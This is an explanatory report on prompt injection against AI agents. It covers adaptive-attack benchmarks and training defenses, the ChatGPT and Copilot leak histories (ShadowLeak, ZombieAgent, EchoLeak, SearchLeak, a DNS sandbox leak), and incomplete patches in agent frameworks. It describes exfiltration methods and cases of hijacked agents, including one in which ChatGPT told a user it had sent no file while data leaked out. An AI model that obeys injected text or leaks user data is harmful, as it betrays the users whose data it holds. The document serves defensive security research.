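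Counting only the first round, attackers won 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds they won 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the ICML conference has a slightly higher range, 8.3–19.0%.)

The researchers also ran a control on three scenarios to check whether attackers were winning just because more attempts gave them more chances to get lucky. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none, so in these scenarios repetition alone didn't help.

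In another control, with Opus as the attacker, memory also helped the defender. Giving it a memory of earlier rounds reduced the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. An attacker can keep the defender from using that memory by opening a new session for each attempt, and the benchmark assumes that attackers do this.

A prompting defense also partially mitigated attacks on the benchmark. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to 0 of 45 in a scenario where the attacker forged reviewers' scores for an academic paper, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the attacker tried to extract a password. The added paragraph dealt with false claims of authority, which the attacker didn't need to make to get the password.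 The 0 of 45 result is encouraging because the attacker was free to adapt, but it comes from one attacking model and a limited number of attempts.

### When more training attacks help less

Developers often harden a model by training it to resist injections that work against it, which suggests that training on more injections should make an agent safer. He et al. tested this with two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections.

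On 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith seemed much more effective than RL-Hammer. It found a working injection for 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the model on each collection, either by having the model copy correct actions recorded on clean text or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They repeated everything with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tried three unfamiliar attacks on each trained agent. In two of these attacks, the injection was revised over about 250 attempts per task.

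The table gives the highest of the three success rates for each agent, over 40 test tasks:

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |

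The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases. However, with 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the two collections differ by only one or two tasks in each of the last three rows. The two Llama collections were also almost the same size. The finding therefore rests mainly on the first row, for which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are for tasks already known to be vulnerable. The experiment also compares the two training collections only with each other, so it doesn't show that either made an agent easier to hijack than no training would have.

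He and colleagues think the generators kept reusing the same strategies. Once a generator has found a strategy that gets an agent to drop the user's request, it can earn its reward by rewording it for each new task. To check this, the researchers had a language model sort the successful injections by strategy and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. If the generators had continued to find new strategies, the score would have kept rising. RL-Hammer's leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine measurements.

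This fits the earlier point that many wordings can share a few constructions. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist one construction thoroughly but remain vulnerable to others.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the generator an extra reward for using a strategy it hasn't used before. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. On the same kind of test, attackers who kept revising their text succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks, depending on the model. PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so the wider range of attacks doesn't fully explain these results.

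The hardened Qwen agent completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so the improvement did not come from the agent doing less overall, which is a common problem. The Llama agents that trained by copying had fairly low attack rates, but they completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, and an agent that completes fewer tasks overall also carries out fewer of an attacker's instructions.

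### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who can email an office once can usually email it again. Anthropic reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

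$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p = 0.047$, an attacker would have about a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The actual rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred, which suggests that in some scenarios the attack keeps failing even when repeated.

A simple model with two groups of scenarios fits the data well. If attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. Other mixtures would fit too, and in some of the resistant scenarios an attack might succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. The pattern still shows defenders that the single-attempt rate badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker and that the formula for independent attempts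 overstates it. Defenders need to know which scenarios are in the vulnerable group.

The setting an agent works in can affect whether attacks succeed more than safeguards do. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the safety report that comes with a new model. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

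### Newer models

Models from mid-2026 do considerably better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

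OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The rate of successful attacks therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. This rate is an average per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that the true chance would be lower, but an average can't show by how much.

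OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. It now uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns by playing against the models it attacks (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend. They point out that in earlier work on image recognition, adversarial training gave real robustness only when the attacks kept improving during training. OpenAI's results suggest the same may be true of language models, and the failure of the three training defenses in the 2025 study shouldn't count against adversarial training in general. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, so the 99.79% is weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

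The outside tests of Google's models described above used Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced, so the results probably understate how well its current models resist injected text.

### Cheap attacks

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some value because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Many real attackers may just copy an injection that worked for someone else.

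Jain and colleagues tested whether attacks can be reused by replaying the input sequences from 62 successful contests without changes. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials, but on a different model in only 11.8%. Success on a different model depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A copied attack is therefore much more likely to work if the target runs a weaker model than the original victim did.

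Layered defenses seem to help against ordinary attackers, even if a determined team can get through them. In the LLMail-Inject contest, far fewer teams beat all the defenses together than beat a single text classifier. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which draws on 279,000 attacks that members of the public wrote for an online game, also recommends layered defenses, along with defenses that respond to an attacker's behavior and limits on what an application is for. It found that protective instructions in a system prompt can make a model less useful to honest users even when they block nothing.

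The main weakness in this argument is that attackers can practice. Several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker can test wordings on a private copy and send only one that passes. The office then receives a single email, with no earlier failed attempts to alert it. Practicing against a commercial model is harder because the attacker has to use the company's service, where the company may notice.

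### What a test of wording leaves out

These experiments mostly measure the simplest form of rerouting, which is rewording the blocked step. Each run in *AutoDojo* fixes which content the attacker controls and which action counts as success, and changes only the injected text. On the office's map, that would mean choosing one of the 18 routes and repeatedly trying to make $F$ true on it. The results would not cover an attacker who fails with an email and then puts the same text in a shared file.

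Getting past $F$ once doesn't complete the chain either. Zhan and colleagues optimized their text for the agent's first action, but stealing data took two actions, one to read the data and one to send it. On the Vicuna agent, the first step succeeded in 90% of cases under adaptive attack, compared with an average of 48% when the defenses faced plain injections. The optimized text had little effect on the second step, which followed a successful first step 75% of the time, compared with 81% for plain injections with no defense. Jain and colleagues' agents ran no tools, so a success there means only that the model produced a forbidden answer.

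The published rates therefore overstate the danger to an agent whose outgoing messages all pass through a reliable gate, because the gate may stop the theft after the model has obeyed the injected text. They also understate the danger when an attacker can choose among several entries and exits. For example, the office's detector could stop every injection in its email, however often the attacker rewrote it, but six routes through the shared files would stay open if nobody had connected the detector to those files.

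## What happened when ChatGPT and Copilot data leaks were fixed one at a time?

The tests of injected text mostly varied the wording and kept the route fixed, whereas in the patch histories of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, the route changed more than the wording. The vendors mostly blocked the ways data could leave, and researchers who could still get an injection through looked for another way to extract it.

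ChatGPT has the better documented sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Began checking the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers | Web pages that ChatGPT opened itself (ShadowLeak) |
| Around August 2025 | Stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses | The choice among ready-made addresses (ZombieAgent) |
| December 16, 2025 | Fixed ZombieAgent | Not publicly known |
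| January 28, 2026 | Described a check of addresses against a public index | The choice among addresses already in the index |
| February 13, 2026 | Launched Lockdown Mode for organizations | Apps that an administrator allows, and the injection itself |
| February 20, 2026 | Finished closing a leak from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code | Not publicly known |

### ShadowLeak and the rule against altering addresses

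In early 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a prompt injection could make ChatGPT leak private text through the web address of an image, which the user's browser would fetch. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the fixes. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, generally blocked images in May 2023. OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, but at first left the check out of its macOS and iOS apps.

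OpenAI's image check also did not cover the pages that ChatGPT opened for itself, as the security firm Radware found in 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour searching the web and any accounts the user has connected. If a user had connected Gmail and asked for research on their inbox, a stranger's email could make the agent open a web address containing private details from other messages. These requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, and Radware saw no limit on them comparable to the one on images. OpenAI seems to have missed a code path, since the image check would probably have stopped ShadowLeak if it had been applied to every request.

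The agent recognized Radware's first attempts as malicious and refused. Radware revised the attack several times before it had a version that worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email with the same text and gives a success rate of 50% in testing. Neither company says how many attempts it made.

Radware reported the leak on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT refused to add anything to a web address or otherwise change it before opening it.

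### ZombieAgent

The new rule stopped ChatGPT from altering the text of an address, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that the choice of address can carry data too. An attacker could supply a set of complete addresses in advance, each standing for a piece of text, and ChatGPT could spell out private information by opening some of them in a particular order.

Rehberger had described this idea in 2023, two years before the rule, but it was less reliable then. Browsers cache pages, so a repeated request might never reach the attacker, and requests could arrive out of order. Radware solved the ordering problem. OpenAI could therefore have learned from published attacks that the rule was incomplete, though not how well the remaining route would work.

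Zvika Babo, who co-led the ShadowLeak research, reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. This is the closest thing to an observed case of rerouting in the public record of ChatGPT, because the same researcher pursued the same goal by one route before a fix and by another after it. It shows that a skilled person could reroute an attack within weeks, but not that any criminal did. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 81 days after the report.

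ZombieAgent also got around OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT's long-term memory, which is on by default and keeps information from one chat to the next. An attacker who could plant an instruction in memory could steal data from every later chat. To prevent this, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in any chat that had already used a connector, which links ChatGPT to an outside account such as Gmail. OpenAI had also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory.

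The first of these rules blocked only one order of events, so ChatGPT could still read memory and then use a connector. A file that the user shared could put an instruction into memory, and from then on the instruction could direct ChatGPT to an email from the attacker. The rule about addresses in memory did not help because the addresses were in the email.

A chat becomes dangerous when it has both read memory and used a connector, in either order. Blocking the combination would have covered both orders, but because memory is on by default, users would have had to choose in every chat between their memories and their connected accounts. A narrower rule could apply only to memories that came from outside content, provided the software reliably recorded where each memory came from.

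Radware also used the memory flaw to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. No rule about web addresses would have prevented this, because the attack did not need to send data out of ChatGPT.

Nobody has published evidence that criminals used either leak. Radware describes only its own tests, and SecurityWeek's independent account, *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, mentions no real attacks. However, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states in its summary that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". The entry labels the summary as AI-generated, and nothing in Radware's report supports the claim.

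The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because only OpenAI could have looked for evidence. As Radware's advisory on ShadowLeak (2025) points out, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so an affected company would have found no trace on its own network.

### Checking links against a public index

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026) describes a different kind of check. A crawler explores the web as a search engine does and records the public addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to open an address by itself, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent can open it. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide.

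OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but gives two reasons why it would not be enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an address on a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

The index check is broader than the earlier rule because it applies whether ChatGPT assembled an address, altered it or received it whole. It should stop ShadowLeak, because an address that contains a detail from someone's inbox is very unlikely to have been on the public web beforehand. It also stops ZombieAgent, which uses addresses the attacker prepared in advance, unless the crawler has already found those addresses.

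According to OpenAI, by March 2026 the link check also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak had exploited, and page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's browser, Atlas. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail before reaching the link check because the model refuses to go along with them, and the check is for the rest.

Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An attacker can still convey data through the choice of address if the addresses are indexed. The owner of a large website or blog probably has enough indexed pages already. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper on the check.

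A single choice among $N$ permitted addresses can reveal up to

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of information. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits, or one letter or digit. Two addresses are enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the office has signed its new lease. A check on each address separately can't close this channel, because every address involved is harmless. Rehberger suggests limiting repetition, either by reusing a stored copy of a page for a few minutes or by refusing to open the same address twice in a session. That would reduce how much data could leave but would still let some out.

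Anthropic made a more restrictive fix to a web-reading tool in its Claude models after researchers used the tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched. This removes choices that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the tool less useful for research, which often involves following links.

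Rehberger also worries that a developer at OpenAI who doesn't know about the check may build a new feature without it. The missing check in the Mac and iPhone apps was a gap of this sort.

The order of events may also be less clear than the table suggests. Radware does not say what the December fix changed, and OpenAI's January post does not mention ZombieAgent or say when the index check went live. Rehberger dates the mitigations in OpenAI's paper to around August 2025. If that is right, some form of the check was already running while ZombieAgent worked, and part of the problem was that it did not yet cover everything.

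### The leak from the code sandbox

ChatGPT can also write and run Python code, for instance to analyze a spreadsheet, in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still let programs look up domain names, which left an unintended way for data to get out.

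Such lookups use DNS, which translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. A lookup for an unfamiliar name passes through a chain of servers until it reaches one run by whoever controls that domain, who can read data placed in the name and send data back in the answer. The researchers used this channel to steal information from a conversation and to run commands in the sandbox. The commands never passed through the chat, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them.

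Unlike ShadowLeak, this attack began when the user either pasted in a prompt that the attacker had passed off as a useful trick or opened a customized version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. No warning appeared, because the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out. In a demonstration with a medical assistant, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the uploaded file anywhere, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and the medical assessment.

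This was probably a separate route that the earlier fixes had never covered, rather than rerouting in the strict sense. The gap was an omission in the sandbox, OpenAI had already found it internally when Check Point reported it, and nothing suggests that the restrictions on web addresses created it. Check Point says the more obvious exits looked well guarded, so the earlier fixes may have encouraged the researchers to look elsewhere. But nobody has shown that anyone who had used the web-address route switched to this one.

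The distinction matters much more for judging how attackers behave than for judging whether ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI finished deploying the repair on February 20, 2026, more than three weeks after it described the index check. During that time, even a perfect check on web addresses would not have stopped data from leaking through domain name lookups, because a lookup doesn't request a web page. The sandbox's ban on outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak if it had covered lookups. Check Point reports only its own demonstrations and mentions no malicious use.

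### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode blocks many of ChatGPT's possible data leak routes at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode for organizations on February 13, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and it stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files. Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its shared editing space.

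Rewording an injection does not get around these restrictions, because they are fixed rules. They are in effect an attempt to cut every attack path at its exit, and they leave the entries open.

Lockdown Mode has known gaps. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, it doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in workspaces that an organization manages. Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action that writes data where an attacker might see it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access, and memory still works. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI says data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

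Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research, and it removes the live browsing that ZombieAgent relied on. It is less clear whether the mode would have stopped the sandbox leak. OpenAI launched the mode a week before it finished fixing that leak, and ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files while the mode is on. Neither OpenAI page mentions name lookups, so the leak may still have worked against users who turned the mode on in its first week.

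The restrictions also make an agent much less useful. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode. Without it, they have only the link check, the model's own resistance to attacks and any other safeguards a feature has.

### EchoLeak

Commentators sometimes describe Microsoft's record as a similar chain, in which one patched leak led to the next. Four published leaks give a more complicated picture:

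| Leak | Product | Way in | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's email attack | Copilot Studio | Email to the agent's inbox | Email sent by the agent | April 2025 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email to the user | Image request through an approved Microsoft service | May 2025 |
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | Public form | Email sent by the agent | By early 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that the user clicks | Image request through an approved Microsoft service | By June 2026 |

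Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organization's mail, files and chats. Copilot Studio is a separate product that companies use to build their own agents.

Exploiting EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) took only one email from outside the organization. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and leaked private data without the user clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May.

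In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Ravia, the team's head, describes how the attack got past several defenses. A classifier that looks for prompt injections missed the email because its text read like instructions to a person. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognize every way of writing a link. The user's browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an address elsewhere on request.

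The researchers changed routes more than once before there was any patch. Their first version needed the user to click a link. Using an image removed the need for a click, but the browser's list of approved sites then blocked the attack. The first approved service they found was in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files, and it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation from the attacker. They kept looking and found one in Teams that required no invitation. Each defense blocked something, but the team still reached its goal because the list of approved sites was long and a single unsuitable entry was enough.

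According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral's later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also records no malicious use. This evidence is better than the evidence for ShadowLeak because it includes a statement from the company that runs the service.

### Did ShareLeak get around the EchoLeak fix?

ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) began with a form on a SharePoint site. Text entered in the form could trigger actions in a connected Copilot agent and make it email customer data to the attacker (Security Boulevard, *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*, 2026). Microsoft's record of the flaw, published by MITRE in January as *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists only Copilot Studio as the affected product.

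ShareLeak was a separate flaw from EchoLeak. It was in a different product, its text came in through a form, and its data left in an email that the agent was allowed to send, so even a perfect repair of links and images in Microsoft 365 Copilot would not have prevented it. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection*, an opinion piece by the engineer Rilton Franzone, presents ShareLeak as a sign of how little the EchoLeak patch had fixed. Franzone is right that the patch closed one hole and left the general method available. But Security Boulevard describes a leak very similar to ShareLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, that also began with a public form and ended with an email. Two companies making the same mistake suggests a common weakness in how developers connect forms to agents, rather than an attacker working around one company's patch.

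ShareLeak has more in common with a leak that the security firm Zenity reported in February 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a copy of a customer service agent, built in Copilot Studio, that acted on any email it received. An outsider could make it reply with customer records. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025, and Zenity's tests suggested that the fix consisted mainly of classifiers that recognize injections. Zenity confirmed that its attack no longer worked but warned that attacks with other wordings would still work.

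The earlier leak and ShareLeak affected the same product and both sent data out by email. They differed only in how the attack got in. ShareLeak may have evaded those classifiers, or Microsoft may not have applied them to forms. No published evidence shows which explanation is right, or that the finders of ShareLeak were responding to the earlier fix. In either case, a classifier would have left the agent able to email customer data to a stranger. Limiting who could receive the agent's email would have blocked that route for both leaks.

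There is no sign that criminals used ShareLeak. CISA's assessment, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists exploitation as "none". Zenity reports only its own tests of the earlier leak.

### SearchLeak

A stronger candidate for a way around the EchoLeak fix appeared in the same product in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the user clicks a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot treats text in the link as a request. Copilot neutralized images in its answers only once an answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen.

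The browser still enforced its list of approved sites, and the data again left through a site on it. This time the site was Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses it receives. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft evidently did not remove every approved service that would forward a request to an outside address, even though EchoLeak had shown the danger of such services. If Microsoft repaired only the Teams service, SearchLeak is a missed code path. This is an inference, because neither research team describes the EchoLeak patch in detail.

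However, different people were involved, so SearchLeak does not show anyone changing course after a patch. Varonis had previously used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the business version. Its entry point therefore came from its own earlier research, not from an attempt to get around the EchoLeak fix. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and Varonis reports no malicious use. Varonis advises companies to treat any approved site that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data.

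Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, could also leak data through an image. Willison reports that it could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. When the user opened a message, it could load an image from an attacker's server and leak data that way, even though only the user could read the message.

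## Why can a patched agent framework stay open through a second code path?

Outsiders can't tell whether SearchLeak used a code path that Microsoft's earlier fix had missed, because Copilot's code is private. Agent frameworks are easier to check. A framework is a software package that supplies the loop around the model and a set of ready-made tools. Many are open source, so anyone can install an old version and test whether a fix worked.

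The simplest test, repeating the reported attack, checks only the code path that attack used. If the office's developers have added a link check for emails but not for shared files, the flaw will look fixed when they resend the original malicious email. To test the invariant that the assistant never opens an unchecked link, they have to find every part of the program that opens links and try each one.

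### PraisonAI's missed path

Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, ran both kinds of test on PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents. PraisonAI can load extra tools from a file of Python code on the machine where it runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40287 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions up to 4.5.138 loaded this file automatically and without validation. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore run code on the machine. (A CVE number is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability.)

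PraisonAI's developers responded by adding a check so that the framework would load the file only if the operator had enabled this. Untrusted tool code should never run without the operator's consent, but the developers added the check to only two of the paths that load the file. They missed a third, in the code that handles templates for "recipes", PraisonAI's name for packaged workflows. NVD's *CVE-2026-44334 Detail* (2026) lists the missed path as a separate flaw, which an outsider could exploit over the network without logging in under the default settings.

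Garware tested the original path and the missed one in three versions:

| PraisonAI version | Path in the original report | Missed path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Someone who tested version 4.6.31 only by replaying the old attack would have concluded that the flaw was gone. The same gate would have stopped the new attack, but the developers had not put it on every code path. In 4.6.32, they added it to the path they had missed.

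Garware inspected the released packages and found that the gate first appears in 4.5.140, although the public record lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version. An operator who installed 4.5.139 as recommended was still open to the original attack.

### A harmless probe and a control

For each flaw, Garware read the advisory and found the code change that fixed it. For PraisonAI, Garware also searched the source code for a second path to the same operation. Garware then ran each version in its own isolated installation and tried to break the invariant with a harmless probe. The PraisonAI probe was a tool file whose code only left a marker to show that it had run.

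Every probe came with a positive control, which is a permitted action that has to succeed if the test is working. In PraisonAI's case, Garware switched on the operator's consent and loaded the same file, which should then run. The two results together give one of three verdicts:

| Positive control | Forbidden effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Seen | Violation |
| Succeeds | Not seen | No violation observed |
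| Fails | Seen or not | Inconclusive |

Without the control, a broken test would look like a successful fix. If the package had not installed properly, or a new version had renamed the loading function, the probe would leave no marker, just as it would if the gate had stopped it. A successful control shows that the probe can reach the code, so a missing marker is evidence that the gate stopped it.

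Garware checked the test under fourteen conditions, twelve of which included a deliberate fault, such as a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run, and all fourteen produced the expected verdict. A leftover marker can make a repaired program look vulnerable, as happened when Garware tried a marker with a fixed name on another framework, Agno. Each marker in the PraisonAI test therefore contains a code that is new for every run.

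The rule about failed controls can hide a real violation. If the probe breaks the invariant but the control fails for an unrelated reason, the verdict is still "inconclusive". Garware accepts this to avoid a false all-clear. A developer who saw the forbidden effect would want to investigate it whatever the control did.

For this test, Garware put the tool file in place and called PraisonAI's loading functions directly. The results therefore show what the framework allowed once such a file was there, but not that an outsider could have completed the earlier steps of an attack.

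### More paths in the same framework

"No violation observed" is a careful phrase, and PraisonAI's later history shows why Garware chose it over "fixed". Version 4.6.32 passed on both tested paths, but OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes two more places that still loaded code without the gate. The developers closed those in 4.6.40. (Garware's paper still lists them as unpatched.)

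GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) sets out the whole series:

| Flaw | Fixed in | What the fix covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | 4.5.128 | Automatic loading in the main tool loader |
| CVE-2026-40287 | 4.5.139, according to the record | The gate, in the main tool loader and one other file |
| CVE-2026-44334 | 4.6.32 | The gate, in the recipe templates |
| CVE-2026-47398 | 4.6.40 | Two more loading points |

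The main tool loader appears in the first two rows, so the first fix was evidently incomplete even on the path it addressed. The change in 4.6.32, a "chokepoint refactor" according to OSV, was meant to bring the loading under common control, but it missed two loading points. The coding tool Cursor has also needed repeated fixes.

Developers can miss a vulnerable path even when the advisory names it. Rapid7 describes another incomplete PraisonAI fix, for a different flaw, in which the original advisory had named four vulnerable functions and the developers repaired only three. Two other functions in the same file, which the advisory had not mentioned, had the same weakness. The advisory had also identified a root cause, which was that the shared code that passes requests to these functions didn't validate their arguments. Validation in that shared code could have protected all six functions.

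Researchers found further paths to the same goal after each fix. The records describe the flaws rather than real attacks, so none of this shows that an attacker changed routes.

### Five other flaws

Garware also tested five fixes in three other agent frameworks, comparing a version from before each fix with one from after it:

| Framework and function | What the invariant forbids | Violation | No violation observed |
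|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Reading or writing files outside the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator | Letting an expression reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, tool dispatch | Running a tool for an unauthorized sender | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reading files outside the permitted folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Writing files outside the permitted folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

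All five fixes held against the probes. The probes only varied the input on the path from the original report, so they provide little evidence about whether other paths stayed open.

The official record for the CrewAI flaw in the table names no fixed version. Outside databases had inferred that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but Garware found that the later release 1.11.0 still let the agent write outside its folder.

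It is harder to say what the invariant was supposed to cover in the expression evaluator, which has a default mode and a trusted mode with fewer restrictions. Earlier fixes had tightened the default mode, but Garware found that expressions could still reach the dangerous functions in trusted mode. Garware does not count those fixes as incomplete, because Langroid's advisories had not yet treated trusted mode's permissiveness as a flaw. This seems fair to the developers, but operators who had trusted mode on were still exposed. Developers can't test an invariant on every path until they have written down which settings it applies to.

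The study is small. Garware worked alone, with help from AI, and nobody else has reproduced the results. Garware hand-picked flaws that were practical to test, including one in Langroid that Garware had discovered and used only for calibration. Only PraisonAI had a true second path. That one case is enough to show that replaying an attack can wrongly suggest a flaw is fixed, but not how often this happens in agent frameworks.

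### How often patches are incomplete

Incomplete patches have a longer record in ordinary software than in agent frameworks. For the newest large count, Qi, Li and Wang (2026, *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*) collected 25,113 CVEs with patches in open-source software, published between 1999 and May 2025. They examined the 1,646 with more than one patch by hand and found that the first patch was incomplete in 641, or about 2.6% of all the CVEs collected.

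The true share is probably higher, because Qi and colleagues could count only follow-up patches listed under the same CVE, and a correction often gets its own CVE number, as PraisonAI's missed paths did. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate that 12% of security fixes were incomplete, which also counts patches that introduced new flaws.

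Developers usually notice an incomplete fix quickly. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give a time, 336 had their last patch within a day of the first. But 37 took more than a month, and during that time attackers can learn from the first patch where to look for the remaining flaw.

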